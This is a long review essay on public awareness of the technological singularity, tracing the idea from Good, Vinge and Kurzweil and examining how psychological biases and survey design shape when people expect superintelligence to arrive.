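# Public awareness of the technological singularity and how communication shapes expectations of when superintelligence will arrive

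## What the singularity is and what it means to think it is near

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world too fast for people to foresee or control. The word comes from mathematics, where dividing by zero gives a singularity, and from physics, where the usual laws break down at the singularity in the centre of a black hole. Technology writers borrowed it as a metaphor for the point beyond which forecasting fails. Some prominent computer scientists and technologists doubt that such a point will come. Those who expect one have given dates from before 2000 to 2045, and in 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that it had already begun.

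Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, and the term covers any AI that changes society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, though some researchers use it more narrowly for AI that can replace most workers. AGI and transformative AI could arrive at different times. A laboratory might have AGI on its own computers for a year before anyone outside lost a job to it, and many systems that each do one trade well could remake the economy without any of them being generally intelligent.

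An intelligence explosion is the process that would take the world from AGI to superintelligence, as machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* gives the usual account, in which an AGI starts to improve itself and soon surpasses its makers, and the singularity follows. Whether this happens depends on *r*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *r* is above 1, each round brings more improvements than the last. If *r* is one half, the first improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. Nobody knows what *r* is for AI research, and it may fall as the easy ideas run out.

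### How the idea reached the public

The earliest use of the word in this sense is attributed to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical change that kept getting faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but cautioned that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect.

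Most later authors trace the idea of superintelligence to a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good, according to Krüger (2021) in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*. In that essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He also wanted it soon, and his abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

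Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. He used the black-hole comparison in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, wrote a novel around the idea in 1986, and in 1993 presented a paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The paper, which spread widely online, called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge listed four ways to get there: a computer that wakes up on its own, large networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued mostly from the steady growth of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years predicting it would arrive within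 thirty years.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, growth in hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and the singularity would never happen.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, brought the idea to general readers and gave the two dates that people still quote. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that it could hold a text conversation that nobody could tell from a human's. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated that date and put the singularity itself at around 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both. By the singularity he means that people will merge with AI, connecting their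 brains to computers in the cloud and multiplying their intelligence millions of times over. Good expected the intelligence explosion to follow quickly on the first ultraintelligent machine and leave humans behind, whereas Kurzweil puts about sixteen years between his two events and expects humans to be part of the explosion, adapting as they go.

### What would count as arrival

The three men would therefore look for different signs of the singularity. Good would look for a machine that designs its successors better than any engineer could. Vinge would look for greater-than-human intelligence of any kind, whether in a computer, a network or an enhanced brain, and for forecasts that fail because of it. Kurzweil would look for machine intelligence inside human brains.

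Company leaders have used the term more loosely. Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, a July 2026 article in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, describes several examples. In March Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had in effect arrived. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". In July Elon Musk posted that we are in the singularity, and within days Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same on a podcast. Huang has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported. His two views are compatible because whether AGI has arrived and whether the singularity is real are separate questions.

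The most usable test of whether the singularity has begun is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own better successor without people directing the work. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) put the question to two South African experts, who both accepted this test. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, said it had begun because Claude, Anthropic's AI, would write the next Claude with only light human oversight. Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science, did not accept that conclusion. OpenAI's Sam Altman had been more careful in a 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with full autonomy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, since Altman had recently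 forecast that AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, considered several definitions of the singularity and found that none had been met. People can still switch the systems off, nobody has merged with a computer, and the future is about as predictable as it was. He also complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He is right that this makes their claims hard to check, and it also makes them hard to refute, which helps the people making them.

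Anyone estimating in December 2026 how soon the singularity would arrive was starting from AI that was already highly capable. The research group METR estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent can complete at least half the time. Shivam gives its figure as about four minutes in March 2024 and roughly twelve hours by early 2026. AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. It had also helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra, and had proved other results that mathematicians had sought for ten years or more. In Anthropic's test of AI agents on an open-ended research problem, however, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

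### Five things that people confuse

Bill Joy, for example, knew about the idea for years before he took it seriously. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article he wrote for *Wired* while he was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, describes a conversation in a hotel bar two years earlier. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle, who held that robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and had always thought of it as science fiction. This time he heard a strong argument, from someone he respected, that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility, and it frightened him. He now thought that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

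This is one man's recollection, in an article meant to alarm its readers, and the conversation was not the only influence on him. Advances in molecular electronics had also persuaded him that computing power would keep growing well past 2010, when he had expected it to stall. He already knew of the idea, but he became worried when he came to expect it sooner.

Researchers studying how a message affects people have to measure at least five things separately: whether people have heard of the idea (awareness), how probable they think it is (perceived likelihood), how soon they expect it (perceived imminence), how much it worries them (concern), and what they want governments to do (support for policy).

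| What a researcher measures | A question that would get at it | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard of the technological singularity? | Yes |
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is it that AI will one day far exceed people at almost everything? | 90 per cent |
| Perceived imminence | In what year do you expect that? | About 2090 |
| Concern | How worried are you about it? | Hardly at all |
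| Support for policy | Should government test powerful AI before companies release it? | Strongly in favour |

Ruth's answers are consistent. She favours testing because she distrusts large companies, and she would say the same about medicines. Now suppose she goes to a lecture and comes out expecting superintelligence in 2040. Her worry may not change, because she might think superintelligence will be a good thing. Or suppose she watches a frightening film and sleeps badly for a week, but still expects superintelligence in 2090. If the aim was to change what people expect and when, a researcher who asked only about worry would wrongly conclude that the film succeeded and the lecture failed.

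Likelihood and imminence are especially easy to confuse because the chance that something happens by a certain year depends on both. Ruth, for example, gives superintelligence a 90 per cent chance of ever arriving, but only a 5 per cent chance of coming by 2040 if it does arrive. Her overall estimate for 2040 is therefore 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent. Her brother gives it only a 40 per cent chance of ever arriving, but he thinks that if it is possible at all it will come quickly, with even odds by 2040. His overall estimate is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, which is more than four times hers. A pollster who asked only whether they believed in superintelligence would wrongly conclude that Ruth thought it more likely by 2040. A pollster who asked only for an arrival year and discarded answers of "never" would leave out the strongest doubters.

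A person's forecast also depends on how they define the event. If Ruth takes AGI to mean a chatbot that passes exams, she will say it arrived years ago. A talk that taught her a stricter definition could lead her to give a later date without changing her beliefs about technology.

### Why the expected date matters

Preparation takes time, so how urgent it seems depends on when people expect superintelligence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies signed a statement that, according to Shivam, asked governments to prepare tools for slowing AI development in case automated research starts to advance faster than the institutions meant to keep up with it. A minister who expects superintelligence in 2090 would be hard to interest in this. Kurzweil makes the same point about his own readers. In 2005 the date he predicted was forty years away and the subject was remote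 from daily life, but a baby born in 2024 would be just finishing college when that date arrived.

Beliefs about timing also matter to companies. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that the stock market and the wider economy had come to depend on enormous spending on AI. Investors who expect a great change soon have more reason to keep funding that spending. The same belief can also bring regulation, and a US executive order in June 2026 had already requested that companies share their systems with the government for evaluation before wider release. Economic officials hear claims about timing directly. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun and urged his audience to prepare for more change than they were expecting (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity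 has begun*).

Vinge doubted that the singularity could be prevented. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, competition would keep the work going, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Campaigners who want a halt have to believe he was wrong about this. But Vinge thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, so a public that sees the change coming could affect how it happens, if not whether it does.

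One worry is that people are complacent. Joy asked why neither he nor anyone else had been more alarmed, and blamed the habit of treating each new breakthrough as routine. When he shared his fears with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy did not find this comforting. The Week reported a similar image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone falling into a black hole passes the point of no return while everything still looks the same. Vinge guessed in 1993 that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace but that its arrival might still be a great surprise. In effect, he predicted that awareness would rise faster than the sense that the singularity was near.

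The opposite worry is that the public believes hype. Marcus regards outlandish claims as practically part of a chief executive's job, and notes that Musk has been making them since 2017. Employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people back. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, blame the way the systems talk. As The Week summarises their case, machine and human intelligence do not sit on a single scale, but people hear fluent language and assume a mind that is catching up with theirs. That is a fair warning about how chatbots talk, but it does less to explain away the mathematics. Clark admits that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it, and his company's income depends on AI. That interest is a reason to check his claims, though it does not make them wrong.

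Both worries can be true of the same country at the same time, and even of the same person, who might believe a boast about 2026 and give no thought to 2035. A campaign that persuades everyone to expect superintelligence sooner would then correct some people and mislead others. The forecasters' record doesn't show who needs correcting. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good predicted, but Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is 2029, and Vinge's window runs to the end of 2030.

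## Why a message might change how soon people expect superintelligence

Ruth, who expects superintelligence in about 2090, might come to expect it sooner because a talk taught her something new about AI, because a film left her with an image she can't forget, or because someone she trusts named an earlier year. Psychologists have theories about how each of these works, and campaigners who warn about AI rely on several of them. The theories grew out of experiments on household chores, word lists, bail hearings and epidemics, so applying them to a date for superintelligence takes an extra inference, which is often weaker than the theory itself.

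### Distance and detail

Construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Temporal Construal* (2003), holds that people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in detail. A researcher planning a study for next year thinks of it as advancing science, but on the day itself thinks of it as typing in data. Trope and Liberman attribute this to habit. People rarely learn the details of an event until it is close, so they come to associate distance with vagueness and keep thinking vaguely about distant events even when they have the details. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) adds three kinds of psychological distance besides time: distance in space, distance between oneself and other people, and distance between real events and merely possible ones.

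People usually doubt a prediction when they think about its details, but they picture distant events without them. They may therefore be as confident about the far future as about next month, or more so. Ruth could firmly believe in her 2090 date with very little basis for it. A message that made her think about chip factories and power stations might make her less sure, though we can't tell from the theory whether her date would then move earlier or later.

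Campaigners usually want a stronger effect, in which a detailed scenario makes superintelligence feel near. The theory predicts the reverse, that distance makes people think less concretely, and even that prediction has held up poorly. In an experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, people imagined doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year, then chose between a description of why someone would do each thing and a description of how. Those who imagined next year chose the more abstract "why" descriptions more often, by a large 0.92 standard deviations. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated this as one of four experiments that 78 laboratories ran on 11,775 people, and found a difference of only 0.08. On average, people who imagined next year chose about a third of one extra abstract description out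 of 19.

People rated next year as much further off than tomorrow but didn't think about it much more abstractly, so a weak sense of distance can't explain the result. Making an event less likely, or moving it to another place, had no detectable effect on abstraction. The participants were mostly young women, and the researchers measured abstraction with a single questionnaire, so some version of the theory may still be right. For now, though, it is a poor basis for a campaign.

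### Examples that come to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one experiment, they asked whether K is more often the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose the first, because words like "kitchen" are easier to think of than words like "ask", although K is more common as the third letter.

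Nobody can recall an example of superintelligence, so people rely on the closest thing they know. For many that is films, which could make a machine takeover seem either more likely or less likely. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) worry that killer robots and charismatic heroes make audiences think of AI takeover as something for superhero villains, much as Joy once dismissed intelligent robots as science fiction.

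Trippenbach and colleagues point to the suicide of Adam Raine, which led to a lawsuit, and suggest that news of such a case makes people think chatbots cause deaths more often than they may actually do. But someone who remembers many stories about harmful chatbots could expect more harm next year and still not expect superintelligence until 2090. Availability affects how likely people think an event is, but it changes when they expect superintelligence only if the examples they remember are of AI rapidly becoming more capable.

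### Misjudging growth that doubles

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying, relates most directly to timing. Suppose a measure of AI ability stands at 1 today and doubles every four months. After three years, or nine doublings, it reaches 2⁹, or 512. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months and expects the same gain of 1 in every later period would predict only 10.

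Suppose superintelligence arrives when the value reaches 512. A person who understands doubling expects it in three years. Someone who forecasts in a straight line expects it in about 170 years, because 511 gains of 1, at four months each, take 2,044 months.

Few people project growth as a perfectly straight line, and how late their estimates are depends on the form their error takes. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe several models. In one, a person's belief is a weighted average of the true curve and the straight line. If the true curve has a weight of only a tenth, the person expects the measure to reach about 60 after three years, when it will actually reach 512. Yet that person still expects it to reach 512 after about four years, because the exponential part soon becomes much larger than the linear part. In an older model, people expect steady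 multiplication but use too small an exponent. If they use a fifth of the true exponent, they expect the measure to take fifteen years to reach 512. The same bias could therefore delay Ruth's date by one year or by more than a century, and a message that corrected it could have a small effect or an enormous one.

The older model came from Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, who in 1975 asked people to continue a series of growing numbers. Nine in ten gave answers below half the correct value. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that people typically took in at most about a fifth of the exponent. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the pandemic. Later researchers found the same underestimation with other methods,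 so the finding doesn't depend on that experiment.

Schonger and Sele tested 227 Swiss university students, none of them in science or mathematics, in March 2020. The students read that a country had 974 cases of a disease and estimated the number after 30 days. The correct answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 when the question gave the growth as 26 per cent a day, and 256,000 when it gave the same growth as a doubling every three days. Most of the students knew that other people underestimate this kind of growth but still underestimated it themselves.

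If the same holds for AI, "doubles every four months" should lead people to expect an earlier date than "grows 19 per cent a month", though the two describe the same growth. Showing people more data might not help. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same rising curve as three, five or seven numbers, and those who saw seven gave estimates about a third as large as those who saw three. They thought people judge growth by the first few gaps between numbers, which look smaller when more numbers are shown. The scale of a graph also matters. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment from the Covid-19 pandemic, people underestimated growth most when the graph had an ordinary scale and did better with a logarithmic one, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity.

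Correcting people's misperception of exponential growth can change what they want done. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told all their American participants that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. Some estimated the total 15 days ahead directly, while others estimated it in three-day steps. The step-by-step group gave final estimates 173 per cent higher and were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Lammers and colleagues suspected that the correction worked because the virus was in the news and threatened people personally. Few people would say the same of superintelligence.

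It is less clear that AI progress is exponential, as this bias requires. METR's figures imply that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every three months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a slower doubling time of seven months and still projects AI roughly 5,000 times as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 by 2030, but cautions that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. Nobody knows what value of such a measure would amount to superintelligence, so the 512 in the example is arbitrary.

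*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two difficult tests. They did so again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts underestimated progress even more. Test scores can't go above 100 per cent, so these errors didn't come from failing to foresee endless doubling. The forecasters and experts may have been too cautious. A listener who learns to expect every trend to keep doubling will also be wrong if progress slows, as Vinge thought growth in hardware might.

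### What people remember and what they shut out

The self-reference effect is the tendency to remember information better when we relate it to ourselves. In a 1977 experiment, Timothy Rogers and colleagues asked people different questions about a list of adjectives, such as whether a word rhymed with another or whether it described them. People later remembered the words best when they had been asked whether the words described them. A forecast tied to the listener's own life should be easier to remember for the same reason, and Kurzweil's remark about babies born in 2024 is a good attempt at one. Someone whose granddaughter was born that year might remember his 2045 date for years without believing it.

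Terror management theory holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people defend themselves by holding on more tightly to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In a 1989 experiment, municipal judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had first answered questions about their own death set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that people who hear that superintelligence will soon kill everyone will cling to the belief that it is far off or impossible, and so expect it later than they did before. But the experiment didn't test how people respond to forecasts, because the judges were punishing someone who had offended against their values.

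### Who names the date, and what happens when it passes

People also judge a claim by who makes it, which psychologists call source credibility. In a 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, students read articles attributed to either a source they trusted or one they didn't. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine, and was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students adopted an article's view when they trusted the source, but four weeks later the gap had disappeared. A forecast about superintelligence should therefore change people's expectations more when it comes from a scientist they respect than from a chief executive who is raising money, but a researcher who questions them the same day may overestimate how long the difference lasts.

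Forecasters can also lose credibility, which was the point of Charles Platt's remark about AI enthusiasts and their thirty-year predictions. The false-alarm or "cry wolf" effect is the loss of trust that follows when warnings keep failing. The best evidence on it comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Most older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found little effect. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, later found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even allowing for storm strength and warning length. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a storm. A county's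 actual false alarm rate helped predict whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual rate predicted neither. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

Tornado warnings differ from AI forecasts in ways that could make false alarms matter more or less for AI. A family that ignores the siren finds out within the hour whether it was right, and taking shelter takes little effort. A prediction of the singularity by 2045 can't be proved wrong until then, or even then if it is vague enough. Tornado warnings also come from one agency, while dozens of people name dates for AI, and a listener may or may not trust the others less when one of them is wrong. If people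 who live with tornadoes don't know how often local warnings fail, few members of the public are likely to know that I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

How a forecaster words the date may matter as much as the date. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, draws on research showing that people stop complying mainly when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that openness about uncertainty can preserve trust. Giving superintelligence a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2030 makes a duller headline than announcing it for 2027, but the forecaster will have much less to explain if the date passes without it.

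### Do extinction warnings fail for psychological reasons?

Trippenbach and colleagues combine several of these theories to argue that talking about extinction won't get the public to press for AI regulation, which is their goal. They say reminders of death make people defensive, and poor intuition for exponential growth makes a scenario such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of AI rapidly improving itself, feel unrealistic. People also have no personal experience of a hostile superintelligence to relate the warning to. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, because these subjects touch people's own lives and examples come easily to mind. In their own message test, extinction scored lowest of six themes, which is consistent with their argument.

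By November 2025 the public had heard three years of prominent warnings, but there was no mass movement and very little searching online for "AI extinction". Yet about 60 per cent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share had held steady, which would be surprising if most people couldn't bear to hear the message. The public also ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change and unemployment, so extinction warnings may have had little effect because people weren't very interested in AI, rather than because they feared death.

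The appeal to terror management also clashes with their best example. They credit the Adam Raine story with a surge of public interest and of searches for AI regulation, and they explain that it was powerful because parents can easily imagine losing a child. But that makes the story a forceful reminder of death. The coronavirus study by Lammers and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with terror management, since people became more willing to act when a deadly threat was made to look bigger.

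Trippenbach and colleagues raise the most obvious counterexample themselves. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, and nuclear war is also an existential threat. They reply that nuclear war wasn't remote from experience, because atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, every schoolchild saw the pictures, and millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War. This defends the claim about personal experience reasonably well, but not the claim about death, because viewers who shut out reminders of death should have shut out the film whatever they knew about Hiroshima. And if pictures in a classroom could make nuclear war feel real to people born after 1945, then films and stories might do the same for AI.

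They were also explaining why people don't act, which is a separate question from when people expect superintelligence. Someone could accept every word of *AI 2027*, move her expected date from 2090 to 2030, and never sign a petition because she thinks nobody can stop superintelligence. Extinction warnings could still change the date people expect, even though they weren't the most motivating message.

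### Where the predictions conflict

The theories conflict most in their predictions about frightening messages that name a near date. Availability and source credibility suggest that a vivid warning from a respected scientist will make people expect superintelligence sooner. Terror management suggests that the same warning will make people expect it later, especially if it sounds near and deadly. To test these predictions against each other, researchers need to ask people when they expect superintelligence as well as how much it worries them.

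If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, messages about jobs should increase support for regulation. But they might not change when Ruth expects superintelligence, or might even make her expect it later if she comes to see chatbots as a problem for employment law and stops thinking about superintelligence. A campaign about jobs could then increase support for regulation without making people expect superintelligence sooner, while extinction warnings could make people expect it sooner without increasing that support.

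It is also uncertain whether people who feel closer to a danger want more done about it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* with two subjects unrelated to superintelligence. Participants spent a few minutes writing a story about their own future while an AI system suggested details. In one experiment, they imagined a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants, and in the other, a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, the writers felt closer to the issue by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but their policy views moved by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

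The researchers asked different questions in the two experiments, which may account for some of that gap. They had also expected satellites to be the easier case because the subject divides people less. Opinion on AI could resemble opinion on either subject. Feeling that an issue touches your own life is different from expecting it soon. The most direct way to separate the two is to give people different arrival dates for advanced AI and compare what they then want governments to do. Researchers have since done this with three dates.

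## What surveys find about when the public expects advanced AI

In the summer of 2023, the median American who expected AGI thought it would arrive within two years. A year later, 72 per cent of Swedes said it would never arrive. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked the question and handled "never" answers, though Americans may also be readier than Swedes to believe in AGI.

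### Two years, or never

In a survey of 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023, the median guess was two years until the first AGI, and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. These medians exclude people who said the event would never happen. The questions were a supplement to the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, and the sample was balanced to match the census (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). Each question about timing began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that" and then named an event. People could type a number, say that it had already happened, or say that it never would.

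Respondents expected "AGI" and "human-level AI" to arrive three years apart, which is odd because many researchers use the two terms for the same thing. The survey team defined robots, sentience and large language models for respondents, but not AGI or superintelligence, to keep the reading light and avoid steering the answers. Someone who had tried ChatGPT that spring may have thought "general" intelligence described it.

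Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* presents these dates as what the median US adult expects, but they are the median only among adults who think the event in question will happen. The estimates are also out of date, since the team planned the supplement as a one-off. The median respondent's two-year estimate pointed to the summer of 2025. That was off by less than a year by Jensen Huang's reckoning, while by Gary Marcus's the date passed without AGI.

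*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of Swedish adults conducted between June and October 2024. Of a random sample of 4,046 people, 1,026 responded, online or on paper. When asked whether AI would produce machines able to do "all types of jobs" to a human standard, 28.4 per cent said it would. Only they were then asked when, with options from less than a year to more than 20 years. On a similar question about superintelligent machines beyond human control, 33.9 per cent said AI would lead to them.

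In the survey of Swedes, the most common date for AGI was 6 to 10 years away, chosen by 8.3 per cent of respondents. About 13 per cent expected AGI within ten years, and only 5.4 per cent chose more than 20 years, so the table of answers doesn't support the abstract's claim that Swedes expect AGI more than 20 years ahead. "More than 20 years" was the most common date for superintelligence, though only about a third of those who expected superintelligence chose it.

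More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do "all types of jobs". These answers may be consistent, because doing every job is a demanding standard. An AI might be able to outwit a government but not do some manual work, such as hanging wallpaper.

Americans in 2025 answered very differently from the Swedes. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports a poll of 2,000 US adults that the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October. The institute had called in 2023 for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The poll asked about "Expert-level AI" (roughly AGI), meaning autonomous systems that match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI" (roughly superintelligence), meaning systems that far exceed the best people at virtually all mental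 work.

Respondents answered the question "When do you think the following will be developed?" by choosing from options that ran from "already exists" to "more than 20 years", plus "never" and "not sure". Very few chose "never" for either expert-level or superhuman AI, and respondents overall expected superhuman AI to come much later than expert-level AI.

In describing the terms, the pollsters told respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, which probably made them less likely to answer that nobody would ever build it. The pollsters also said that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks, but this seems to have had little effect, because few respondents expected it to follow quickly. The number of doubters also depended on how the pollsters asked: in a separate question in the same poll about how development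 would go, 15 per cent expected something to prevent expert-level AI and 23 per cent expected something to prevent superhuman AI.

### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

In August 2026 Anthropic compared the public's expectations of AI with those of its own employees (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff. The researchers asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not any employer used it that way. Among the adults, 39 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of the staff.

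Some coverage overstated what people expect. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reported that people expect AI to make such a discovery, which is a stronger claim than saying they expect it to be able to make one.

Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought it could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 per cent of the public thought AI would never do it, compared with at most 2 per cent of staff.

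The gap was as wide in expectations about people's own jobs. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 75 per cent of their working hours by 2030, while US workers expected 28 per cent. Yet the two groups seemed to reason alike about the consequences, because in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 per cent. Growth in 2025 was 2.2 per cent, and it's hard to believe that the typical American expects more than double that, so the 5.4 per cent figure probably reflects the model as much as people's answers.

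A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains that the 39 per cent excludes adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 per cent depending on the question. Counting them lowers the share of all adults who expected a Nobel-level ability by 2030 to between 31 and 34 per cent. Morning Consult repeated the question in September and got 44 per cent, again without the don't-knows. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, so the survey missed anyone who doesn't use the internet.

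Anthropic sells Claude, and the company's value depends on what investors think AI will be able to do. In November 2026, three months after the survey, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts the company's value at $1 trillion. People with that much money at stake have a reason to believe in AI apart from the evidence. The 91 per cent figure therefore shows what the people building Claude believe, but is only weak evidence that they are right.

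However, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, argued that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its staff may be seeing changes before others do. Some of their answers are also unflattering to the product. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, most staff expected US unemployment to rise from 4.2 per cent now to more than 12 per cent in 2030. A company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to publicise that, although a frightening forecast can also make a product sound powerful.

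### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

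In April and May 2026 the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, telling respondents to assume that this would happen this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published that June, reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those dates are about two decades later than the year in which nearly all of Anthropic's staff expected Nobel-level ability. Both forecasts could be right, because "every" occupation includes the one that AI takes longest to master. An AI system might make a great discovery in chemistry in 2030 and still be worse than a very good divorce lawyer in 2045.

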